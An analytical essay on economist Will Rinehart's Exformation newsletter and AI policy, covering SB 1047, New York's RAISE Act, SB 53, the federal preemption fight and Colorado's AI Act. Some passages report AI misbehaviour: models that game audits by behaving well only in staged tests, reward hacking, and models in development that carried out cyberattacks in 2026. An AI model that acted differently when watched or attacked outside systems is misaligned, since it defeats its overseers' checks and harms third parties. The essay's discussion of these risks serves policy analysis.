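# Exformation: Will Rinehart's newsletter on technology policy and AI regulation

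## The newsletter, its author and his view of risk

Exformation is a free Substack newsletter on technology policy by Will Rinehart, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington. Its tagline is "Tech policy from an outsider, inside the beltway". The beltway is the ring road around Washington and, by extension, federal politics. The newsletter comes out about once a month. Reletter's directory entry, *Exformation*, lists 37 issues as of early May 2026. The three latest at that point were all about AI: a launch notice for a website that tracks AI legislation, an essay on whether competition makes AI safer, and an essay on what thinking machines imply about people. AEI also carries all three, but without the personal updates that open the two essays on Substack, one of which starts with Rinehart's wedding.

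Rinehart worked on telecommunications and internet policy before turning to AI. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's biographical page, *William Rinehart*, he worked at the International Center for Law & Economics and TechFreedom, directed technology and innovation policy at the American Action Forum, and then joined the Center itself, which is based at Utah State University, as a senior research fellow. He later moved to AEI. The International Center for Law & Economics' *William Rinehart* also lists a bachelor's degree in political science from the University of Illinois, a master's in applied economics from Johns Hopkins, and service on two Federal Communications Commission advisory committees.

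These are mostly free-market organisations, and his position has been steady across them. In the American Action Forum's *Primer* (2019), which he wrote nearly four years before ChatGPT appeared, he told policymakers that premature regulation would probably harm innovation. He argued that forecasts of technology more than a decade ahead had been hardly more accurate than a coin flip. He also argued that AI, like electricity or the steam engine, would enter every industry differently, so a single legal framework would fit badly. An early law, he added, would send investors and inventors elsewhere, and he cited Europe's privacy rules as support but gave no figures. In the meantime he recommended "soft law", meaning informal norms and non-binding guidance that companies, agencies and other groups work out together.

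In the American Action Forum primer, Rinehart advised policymakers to worry less about the Terminator because researchers in the field had more concrete problems. These included reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted, as well as how to supervise AI systems at scale and how to stop undesirable behaviour while a system is still learning. He meant this as reassurance, but the same problems now alarm people and make up much of what researchers call alignment, the work of making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend.

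Rinehart's newest project is AI Policy Hub, a reference site he introduced on April 29 in *Introducing My New AI Tracking Site* (2026). He tied it to a run of violence in which someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis council member who backed a data centre. He compared the moment with that of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. In his view, they turned to sabotage because the law had effectively banned wage bargaining and left them no lawful way to contest the change. He argued that Americans do have lawful ways to contest change, and that Senator Bernie Sanders is wrong to call AI "completely unregulated". The site is meant to show people what government is doing.

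The site began as a list of executive orders, memoranda and agency documents, now more than 200, from the two Trump administrations and the Biden administration. Rinehart later added a bill tracker. Every Monday morning a script searches LegiScan, a database of American legislation, for state bills that mention any of eight terms: artificial intelligence, machine learning, algorithm, automated decision, facial recognition, generative AI, deepfake, or large language model (LLM), a type of AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that is trained on text and answers in text. The script saves the results as spreadsheet files, and the site rebuilds itself from them. The site has a map of state bills and a searchable table of federal ones with sponsors, committees and status. It also has a page of official statistics on jobs, wages and productivity, and a reprint of Rinehart's congressional testimony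 on AI and the economy. He plans to have Claude analyse the bills after he finishes a first pass himself.

The tracker searches by keyword, so its count includes bills that mention an algorithm in passing and leaves out bills that regulate AI under another name. Most bills also never become law. Rinehart lists current laws and court cases among the things he still has to add, and a full answer to Sanders would need both.

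### Anticipation and resilience

Rinehart bases his distrust of early rules on a theory from the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's book *Searching for Safety* (1988). Wildavsky distinguished two strategies for dealing with risk. Anticipation means predicting a harm and preventing it. Resilience means building the capacity to absorb harms, recover and learn from them. For example, a town could anticipate floods by raising a dam to the height of the worst flood forecast. Or it could build resilience by keeping rescue crews, spare supplies and money in reserve, which would also help in an earthquake that nobody forecast.

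Wildavsky preferred resilience in most cases because he doubted that anyone knows in advance what is safe. People often find out only afterwards whether a precaution made them safer. If he is right, people learn about safety mainly through trial and error, and a society that forbids the trials gives up what it would have learned from them. Each corrected error also makes the next one easier to correct.

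*Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), a short post on AEI's blog, applies three of Wildavsky's principles to AI and uses California's vetoed SB 1047 as the example of a law that got them wrong. The first principle is that some uncertainty always remains. The second, which Wildavsky called the axiom of connectedness, is that the same objects and practices carry both safety and danger, so removing an old risk brings in a new one. The third, the rule of sacrifice, is that a whole system stays stable only if its parts may take risks and sometimes fail. The post concludes from these principles that AI safety is inseparable from AI progress, and that open-source AI, which outsiders can inspect and modify, should be a cornerstone of any safety strategy.

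The argument here depends mostly on the rule of sacrifice, which works only if a failure stays contained. When one restaurant fails, for example, the others learn from it and people in the city can still eat. Whether the failures of AI systems stay contained is a factual question that Wildavsky's principles cannot settle.

Rinehart's writing on data centres suggests what he dislikes about precaution in practice. *The Political Backlash to Data Centers* (2026) reviews bills in five states that would pause or restrict construction until officials have studied the costs. The strictest, in New York, would block permits for at least three years and sets no end date. Several would cover much more than the giant facilities that worry people. Virginia's one-megawatt threshold, for example, would catch university research centres and regional telephone companies. Rinehart called the moratoria "blunt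 instruments" that offer no mechanism for dealing with the strain on grids and water. His own description of the New York bill is more favourable, though. The state would have to complete an environmental study of data centres within 18 months, and the study could set conditions for new ones. That may be slow and heavy-handed, but the state would learn something during the wait.

Rinehart has been openly sceptical about the largest risks. His column *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (2024), written for Techne, his newsletter at The Dispatch, reports on about a dozen meetings with people from the AI safety movement, nearly all of whom cared most about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent global tyranny. Rinehart sided with the economist Tyler Cowen, who recommends "radical agnosticism" because every specific story about the far future is unlikely,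 and the story in which AI kills everyone is one among many. He also cited the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa's complaint that people quote a probability of doom without defining doom. That complaint is fair, but Cowen's point is weaker support for scepticism, because agnosticism about a danger gives no reason to treat its probability as small.

Rinehart holds these views while taking the technology's abilities seriously. *The Phenomenology of Getting AGI-Pilled* (2026) takes its title from slang for becoming convinced that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, is a serious prospect. In it, Rinehart wrote that LLMs now come close to human writing and reasoning, and that this unsettles old ideas about what is distinctively human. He still thought their prose fell short of a real author's voice, and he attributed the fear of a murderous AI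 largely to people projecting their own tendencies onto a machine.

### Competition and the audit score

Wildavsky's theory would predict that AI gets safer as companies build more of it. Rinehart claimed that this had happened in an April 2026 essay, *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*. The essay starts from a conversation after a panel at the University of Chicago. An audience member feared a race to the bottom among the makers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, in which rivals would skimp on testing to release sooner. Rinehart answered that there had been a race to the bottom, but that it was misalignment that had fallen. He argued that pressure to release new models had given companies a strong incentive to build better tools for checking them.

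His main example is Petri, an automated tool that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, uses to audit its models. One AI model, the auditor, puts the model being tested, the target, through a realistic scenario over many turns of conversation. It tries to draw out deception, sabotage, help with misuse, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and other bad behaviour. A separate judge model then scores the exchange. For example, the auditor might give the target a job at an invented company, arrange for it to make a mistake, and ask for a progress report. The judge would give the target a bad mark if the report hid the mistake. The marks from many such conversations yield a misalignment score, where lower is better.

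This appeals to engineers because they now have a number to improve. Rinehart quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as saying that "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on". To hill-climb is to change a system a little at a time and keep the changes that improve the score. Before such tools, a developer who wanted to know whether a new training method made a model more honest had to rely on people reading transcripts, which is slow and hard to repeat consistently.

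According to Rinehart, misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 even as models grew more capable, with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all making significant progress. He gives no figures for how far the scores fell or how much bad behaviour remained. He adds that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, "is a different story altogether". He also cautions that risk does not necessarily change in step with capability, so the trend may not continue after the next large jump, and he mentions Anthropic's Mythos model as the kind of system that could test it. He still thinks stopping would be a mistake, because it would forfeit the knowledge needed to manage the danger.

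His one-sentence remark about xAI deserves more discussion. xAI competes in the same market as the other three companies, for many of the same customers, so if competition alone pushed companies towards alignment, it should have pushed xAI too. Something else must separate the companies, perhaps the convictions of their staff or the demands of their particular customers, and he does not try to isolate the effect of competition from these other factors.

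Competition should help with part of the problem, because a business that pays for an AI agent does not want one that lies about its work, so a developer that fixes the lying gains customers. The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on someone who is not a customer. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes experiments at AI companies that led, in the summer of 2026, to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models were still in development or testing, and the victims had bought nothing. According to one press account cited in the paper, the companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

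Petri records how a model behaves in conversations that an auditor has staged. A model that can tell a staged conversation from a real one may behave well only in the staged one. Hill-climbing, in which developers adjust a model until its score improves, can make this worse, because they may remove only the forms of bad behaviour that the auditor provokes and the judge notices. The chart would look the same if they had removed the bad behaviour altogether. A good score is therefore weak evidence about how the model behaves in situations nobody staged, though a bad score does show that it misbehaves in at least some situations. Leike called the metric imperfect and claimed only that it had proved extremely useful for his team's work.

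In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report. METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low as of July, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. That is awkward for Rinehart, because capabilities keep growing. The UK AI Security Institute has since reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

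OpenAI's experience is more mixed. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short of OpenAI's alignment standards in internal safety tests. Alignment therefore does not automatically improve with each release. But the tests caught the problem and OpenAI held the model back in the middle of a commercial race, which is roughly what Rinehart told the worried man in Chicago to expect.

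### Harms that allow no second try

Resilience depends on a society surviving to learn from harm, as it can after a cyberattack or a bad product but not after its own extinction. In his 2024 column, Rinehart discusses economists' precise version of this worry. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that even a society with no particular fear of risk can do better by delaying a step, because waiting keeps its options open. Their result depends on the step being irreversible, a condition that Rinehart's summary leaves out. He stresses a later point from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, that society goes without the benefits while it waits.

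Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology would earn 10 in its first year, after which everyone learns whether it is safe or ruinous. There is a 90 percent chance that it is safe and earns a further 100, and a 10 percent chance that it is ruinous and costs 150. If nobody can reverse the ruin, going ahead at once is worth 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150 = 85 on average. Waiting a year, and then going ahead only if the technology is safe, is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, so waiting is better. If people can switch the technology off before it does its damage, going ahead at once is worth 10 + 90 = 100, which is better than waiting. Dixit and Pindyck's point concerns the first-year earnings. If these rise from 10 to 20, going ahead at once is better even when the ruin is permanent, by 95 to 90.

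Wildavsky would dispute a different assumption, that the information arrives whether or not anyone builds the technology. If people learn only by building, they learn nothing by waiting a year, and they lose 10. This argument is the strongest part of Rinehart's case against pausing, and it is at least partly right for AI, since nobody could have audited the models of 2025 before they existed.

The natural compromise is to build the model and study it in confinement before anyone outside can use it. That keeps most of the learning and limits the damage from a failed trial. It works only if the confinement holds, and in the summer's incidents it did not. MacCarthy and Beier conclude that the law should cover development and testing as well as release. Rinehart could fairly reply that the damage was recoverable and that the companies are now studying what went wrong, as Wildavsky would wish,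 though that reply covers only the harms that have occurred so far.

For harms that would be final, Rinehart's 2024 column argues instead that if advanced AI reduces mortality, people should be willing to bear "even large existential risks". This is a value judgement, which no audit score can support or refute. Even within Anthropic, the company whose optimism he quotes, people disagree about how large the risk might be. Leike writes that alignment increasingly looks solvable. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, endorsed a departing colleague's warning in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and put his own estimate of the danger above 10 percent. Both men can be right, since a solvable problem may still go unsolved for too long. But a reader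 who accepts Hubinger's figure and does not share Rinehart's tolerance for large risks has little reason to rely on resilience alone.

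## California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophes. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Rinehart wrote two articles against it for Techne. *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (2024) appeared in May, and *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* (2024) followed in September, after the legislature had rewritten much of the bill.

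### What the bill required

Both versions of the bill set a threshold of 10^26 operations, the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. According to estimates in Rinehart's May article, GPT-4 had taken about a fifth of that and Google's Gemini Ultra about half, so the bill would have applied first to the next generation of models. The May version also covered any model likely to score as well on common tests as one trained with 10^26 operations. Rinehart objected that this clause would cover ever smaller models, because developers keep learning to get the same scores with less computation. It was a good objection, and the legislature replaced the clause with a requirement that the computation also cost more than $100 million.

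The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer, before training a model, to protect it from theft, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The protocol had to include tests for whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight; or other harms of comparable severity. The developer also had to publish a redacted protocol, hire an outside auditor every year from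 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

*Guide to SB 1047*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, lists the main amendments. The table compares the two versions.

| | May 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10^26 operations, or likely to perform as well | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computation |
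| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law |
| Unreasonable risk | Developer may not start training | Developer may not release the model or put it to use |
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division with binding guidance | Nine-member board; developers must consider official guidance |
| Fines | 10 percent of training cost, then 30 percent | Same rates, but only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |

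The fines for a model that cost $100 million to train could therefore reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Rinehart wrote in September that the requirements had not substantially changed. That is fair for the list of duties, but he did not mention that the fines now depended on harm or imminent danger. Mowshowitz overstated this limit, saying that a fine would require a critical harm, when the text allowed one after any death, injury or property damage that a violation caused.

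### Whether code is speech

Rinehart argued that much of the bill was "probably illegal under the First Amendment", a phrase the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, used on its campaign page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. Rinehart relied on two appeals court rulings about encryption software, whose export the federal government then restricted. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in 1999 that a mathematician's encryption source code was expression. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. If code is speech, a state restricts speech when it tells developers which models they may release or makes them build an off switch.

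Neither case supports that much. The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear *Bernstein*, withdrew the opinion and never replaced it, so the ruling binds no court. *Junger* still stands, but the Sixth Circuit called for intermediate scrutiny, which lets a government burden speech if its rule serves an important purpose other than suppressing ideas and does not burden much more speech than necessary. The court did not decide whether the export rules passed that test. A year later, in *Corley*, the Second Circuit applied the same test to software that unlocked DVDs. It upheld the federal law against distributing the software because the law targeted what the code did.

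The Third Circuit's February ruling in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) is worse for Rinehart. The publisher of files for 3D-printing guns argued that all code is speech. The court held instead that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that anyone who claims its protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. In April the judges refused to rehear the case, as Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree.

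Model weights, the numbers that training produces, look more like functional code than like a mathematician's published algorithm, since nobody reads them to learn an idea. Developers have a better First Amendment argument for the text their models generate, because people read it. Rinehart also cites John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who thinks the First Amendment may protect training on lawfully gathered data but calls that argument untested.

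The publication duties were more open to legal challenge because they would have compelled companies to speak. A similar California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since January 2026. xAI sued, and in March a federal judge declined to suspend the law during the case. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the company had not shown it was likely to win, but MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that the judge saw "a distinct possibility" that it would. The case is now before the Ninth Circuit, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* notes, and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, has sided with California. On this evidence, SB 1047 would have faced a serious lawsuit, but "probably illegal" was too strong.

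### Customer records

Rinehart's narrower legal argument is stronger. SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify any customer who used enough computation to train a covered model. They would have had to record the customer's name, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses, and give the attorney general "appropriate records" on request. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, limits when companies that store or process people's electronic data may give customer records to the government. Citing the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston, Rinehart argued that officials need a subpoena or court order to get such information, not just a request.

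The conflict would not have invalidated the whole bill, however. Under one clause, the chapter did not apply wherever federal law overrode it, so a court could have removed only the requirement to hand over records. Companies would still have collected them, and the attorney general could have subpoenaed the records. A court might also have read "appropriate records" to mean a company's procedures rather than its customers' details.

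### The ten-trillion-dollar precaution

The bill required reasonable care, and Rinehart complained that reasonableness is hard to define. To show where the standard might lead, he quoted a commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, who applied a formula from negligence law under which a person must take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the accident times the loss. The commenter set the loss at $100 trillion, as a value for the world economy, and the probability that AI destroys it at 10 percent. The product is $10 trillion, so the law would seem to demand any precaution that costs less than that. Rinehart agreed that this was absurd and blamed the attempt to write such ideas into law.

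The calculation assumes that every precaution removes the entire risk. A real precaution removes only part of it, and only that part belongs in the formula. If a test lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, it is worth 0.001 × $100 trillion = $100 billion, a hundredth of the commenter's figure. If it lowers the chance by one in a million, it is worth $100 million.

That is still a great deal to spend on one test, about as much as training the cheapest covered model. But the amount is large because it assumes a 10 percent chance of losing everything, and anyone who believed that would want large precautions whether or not a statute used the word "reasonable". The bill's own threshold of $500 million in damage produces ordinary sums. If a model has a 1 percent chance of enabling a $500 million cyberattack and a safeguard halves that chance, the safeguard is worth 0.005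 × $500 million = $2.5 million.

Courts would also have had more than a formula to apply, because the bill listed four considerations: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that negligence law has long required developers to take reasonable care, so the bill mostly spelled out the steps. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* makes the same point.

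A more realistic worry is that a jury would judge a developer in hindsight. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a hypothetical developer who adopts sensible safeguards today and faces a jury years later, when opinion about AI has changed. The four considerations would have helped such a developer but not guaranteed protection, because the bill called them "relevant but not conclusive".

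### Agencies and Congress

Rinehart accused Alexander and Mowshowitz of "a naivete about legal processes and history". Alexander had written that the same bill could turn out excellent or terrible, depending on whether well-meaning people or idiots interpreted it. Rinehart replied that well-meaning agencies are a danger too, because they test the limits of their authority. The Federal Communications Commission, for example, has spent two decades in court over how it interprets its powers, and the Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate tobacco under its authority over "drugs" and "devices".

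Rinehart caught Mowshowitz in a mistake of this kind. An early section of the bill, which the legislature later dropped, required cluster operators to publish uniform prices and banned "noncompetitive activity" in setting them. Mowshowitz wondered why anyone would outlaw what was already illegal. Rinehart, who had followed telecommunications policy for years, recognised the section as rate regulation, in which officials end up deciding what a company may charge.

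Rinehart's criticism applies less well to Alexander, who raised the problem himself in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, the post that Rinehart quotes, citing courts that had gradually stretched the Civil Rights Act. He answered that SB 1047 was clearer than most laws, including the rules for medicine and aerospace. The amendments then removed much of what an ambitious agency could have used, including the Frontier Model Division. Officials could change the computation threshold but not the $100 million one. They would still have written the rules for auditors, and the phrase "other grave harms" left the attorney general some room to argue.

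Rinehart's last objection was that if the models are as dangerous as some claim, the federal government should regulate them. He has a good case, since a biological weapon would threaten people outside California too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise named national security risks as an obvious place for Congress to start. But Congress had passed no such law, and the objection is no reason for a state to go unprotected in the meantime. Congress could still have overridden the bill with a later law.

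### The supporters' case and the veto

Alexander and Mowshowitz thought the bill's requirements were light. Alexander estimated that safety testing would add less than 1 percent to the cost of training a GPT-5-class model, and noted that every large developer except Meta already did similar tests. He offered to bet that no big AI company would leave California over the bill or report spending a large share of its budget on compliance. He also had reservations about the early version, which banned developers from starting to train a risky model. The ban puzzled him because developers can test a model only after training it. The final bill applied the ban to release instead.

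Mowshowitz saw transparency as the main benefit. Developers would have to publish their safety plans and test results, outsiders could compare them, and a company with a poor plan would face public pressure before anything went wrong. He also warned that any law California wrote after a disaster would be much worse for the industry.

Dean Ball, a critic whom Rinehart quoted with approval, nearly conceded the point about cost. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that if the danger were established, something like the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to reduce it. He did not think it was established, so the real disagreement was about the danger. In the passage Rinehart quoted, Ball had dismissed models that break the law on their own as "the stuff of science fiction". Models have since behaved this way in the cyberattacks of summer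 2026 that MacCarthy and Beier describe, but whether such an attack could do $500 million of damage is still a matter of forecasting.

Newsom's reasons for the veto mostly differed from Rinehart's. In his veto message, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove as dangerous. He also objected that it didn't consider whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the view that national security left the state no role. He mentioned neither free speech nor the Stored Communications Act. He and Rinehart agreed mainly that the evidence did not yet justify the bill.

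The bill's supporters did not believe Newsom. Alexander wrote that nobody had objected that the bill regulated small models too little, and he suspected that wealthy donors had persuaded the governor. Whatever the motive, Rinehart hardly considered the veto a victory, because Newsom's stated reasons pointed towards rules on how people use AI, which would reach far more businesses than SB 1047 would have.

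### The RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores, took the same approach. Rinehart (2025) criticized it in the City Journal article *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* while it was still before the legislature. As he described it, the bill covered frontier models that cost $100 million or more to train, and models built on them. Developers would have to test these models, reduce the risks they found, undergo outside audits, report dangerous incidents, keep test records for five years and hold back "unreasonably" risky models. The penalties started at 5 percent of computing cost and rose to 15 percent. Rinehart put the fines at $5 million to $15 million, which is the range for the cheapest covered model. For a model that cost $1 billion, the range would be $50 million to $150 million.

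He mainly argued that the model is the wrong place to look for safety. He cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that people can put even a "safe" model to malicious use, and he noted that companies now rely on filters, human oversight and live monitoring around the model. This is a good reason not to dictate by law how developers train their models, but a weaker reason to leave developers alone, because they run the filters. Rinehart describes RAISE as a duty to reduce risk, and such a duty leaves developers free to use filters if those work best. Once a company publishes a model's weights, however, anyone who runs a copy can leave the filters out. Alexander had made this point about SB 1047, arguing that a state can hardly expect terrorists who retrain a published model to obey its rules on use.

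Rinehart also wrote that "the real risks lie in the accessibility of dangerous precursor materials", meaning the ingredients of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He offered no evidence for this claim, which would need a lot because an attacker needs both materials and know-how. As an illustration, suppose a group has a 1 percent chance of getting the materials and then a 1 percent chance of making them work. Its overall chance is 1 in 10,000. If an AI model raises the second figure to 10 percent, the overall chance becomes 1 in 1,000, even though the materials are no easier to get. Tighter control of materials would help as much as preventing that increase, so a government has reason to do both. Controlling materials would not prevent cyberattacks, which don't require them.

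His third complaint was that the requirements were redundant. He asked why a developer must show that releasing a model is reasonable if an auditor has already certified that the developer follows its safety protocol. But a developer can follow a poor protocol exactly, and a good protocol can reveal a danger that the developer then ignores. He also asked why a developer with working protocols should keep records for five years, but after an accident, investigators would need those records to learn whether the protocols had worked. He had a fair point that the requirements add up, though by his own estimate, which he got by asking LLMs, compliance would take roughly one full-time employee in the first year.

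New York's legislature passed the bill the same month. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to a new law in California.

### SB 53 and the fight over preemption

That California law was SB 53, also by Wiener, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), it mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework, post a report with each new frontier model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) reports that lawmakers limited the heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, dropped a plan for independent audits, and cut the maximum fine from $10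 million to $1 million. The law sets no standard that a framework must meet. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes the change as a shift from liability to transparency.

Most of what Rinehart disliked in SB 1047 is missing from SB 53, including the off switch, the customer checks and the general duty of reasonable care. His objection to states acting separately still applies. He explained it in a June 2025 Exformation essay, *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!*, which backed a proposal in Congress to bar state AI regulation for ten years. States had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills that year, and he feared a repeat of privacy law, where 19 states had each passed a different statute. An executive at a large technology company had told him that the firm could be legally "defensible" but perhaps never "technically compliant". Rinehart argued that a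 pause would give companies certainty and force Congress to act, because its members could no longer say that the states were dealing with the problem. He gave the proposal two cheers instead of three because he thought ten years was too long and would have been content with five.

Rinehart described the moratorium as a halt to new AI-specific rules. The Carnegie Endowment describes the original provision as more drastic, since it would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws without putting a federal law in their place. The proposal is also in tension with Rinehart's own preference for trial and error, because fifty states trying different rules can show which ones work. He could answer that a company operating nationwide has to obey all fifty states' rules at once, so one state's mistake has effects beyond its borders.

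The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, 2025. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) interprets this as a clear rejection of the idea. The federal government has since turned to the courts. According to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, xAI sued in April 2026 to stop Colorado's AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked enforcement entirely. Because the state had already agreed to the pause, the order is a poor guide to how a court would rule if a state defended its law.

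## Colorado's AI Act and the cost of rules on automated decisions

In 2024 Colorado passed what its backers called the first comprehensive AI law in the United States, but replaced it in 2026 before any of it had taken effect. The Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205, dealt with software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment, so it applied to ordinary employers and landlords as well as to AI companies. It had little to do with the catastrophes that SB 1047 and RAISE were meant to prevent. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), an Exformation article, Rinehart estimated the cost of laws like this one, but his ten-year totals are about ten times larger than his own inputs imply.

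### What the 2024 act required

The act regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning any system that made a consequential decision about a person or was a substantial factor in one. Consequential decisions included those about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and legal services. The act gave duties to developers, the firms that build such systems, and deployers, the firms that use them to make decisions. According to *Colorado's SB24-205*, a set of slides on the New Mexico legislature's website, both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful discrimination, for example by race, sex or disability, that results from using an AI system.

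A company selling a tool that ranks job applicants, for example, would have had to give each employer who bought it documents on the tool's intended uses, testing, data and risks. The employer would have had to adopt a risk management policy, write an impact assessment before using the tool, tell applicants about the tool, explain rejections and let people correct wrong data. Only the state's attorney general could have enforced these duties.

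The case for the act is that discrimination in hiring was already illegal, but rejected applicants have little way to detect it. An applicant cannot see the score a hiring tool gave her or tell whether it marks down people like her. The developer can test for that, and the employer can compare results across all its applicants, so it makes sense to have them check. A flaw in a popular tool also affects applicants at every company that buys it, so one good test could prevent thousands of unfair rejections.

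### The 2026 replacement

Businesses objected to the act from the start. Governor Jared Polis called a special session in August 2025, but legislators could not agree on changes and only moved the starting date from February to June 2026. A working group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts then negotiated a new bill, while xAI and the Justice Department challenged the existing act in court. Polis signed the new bill, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, and most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

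The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management policy and the impact assessment. A deployer must instead tell people that it uses automated decision-making technology (ADMT), software that makes or helps make decisions about people (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). Someone who gets a bad result can ask for the data, correct mistakes in it and have a human review the decision. Ordinary discrimination law still applies.

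In other respects the new law is broader. It covers any technology that uses computation on personal data and materially influences a consequential decision, whether or not it is considered AI. It also removes exemptions for banks and credit unions. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* predicts that many firms will keep testing their systems anyway, because the law divides liability for discrimination by fault and forbids contracts that shift that liability to someone else. If so, dropping the impact assessment requirement will save firms less than it seems.

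The attorney general is still writing the detailed rules. Under the October 2026 draft, officials would presume that a tool influenced a decision if the person deciding saw its output and reached the same result. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this would include reviewers who reached the same conclusion independently. The objection is reasonable, although the draft lets firms rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked for stronger rules. The Federal Trade Commission has suggested in a proposed policy statement that federal law may override even the new version.

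Crenshaw also complained that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of what its rules would cost businesses. Rinehart's method is meant to produce such estimates quickly.

### Asking LLMs to count the hours

Rinehart gauged Colorado's costs indirectly, using California's official cost estimate for two sets of rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law. One set requires businesses to assess the risks when their use of personal information threatens people's privacy. The other requires them to tell people about automated decision-making technology and, in many cases, let them opt out of it. Because Colorado's act and a Connecticut proposal had similar provisions, he called California's estimate "a lower bound" for what AI regulation might cost elsewhere.

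That cannot be true of the total, because California has more than six times Colorado's population. It was plausible for the cost per firm under the 2024 act, but SB 26-189 requires neither an impact assessment nor an opt-out. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that California's rules exempt a company with less than about $28 million in yearly revenue unless it handles or sells a lot of personal data. Colorado's law has no size limit and also covers nonprofits. A larger share of organisations will therefore have to comply in Colorado than in California, but each will probably pay less.

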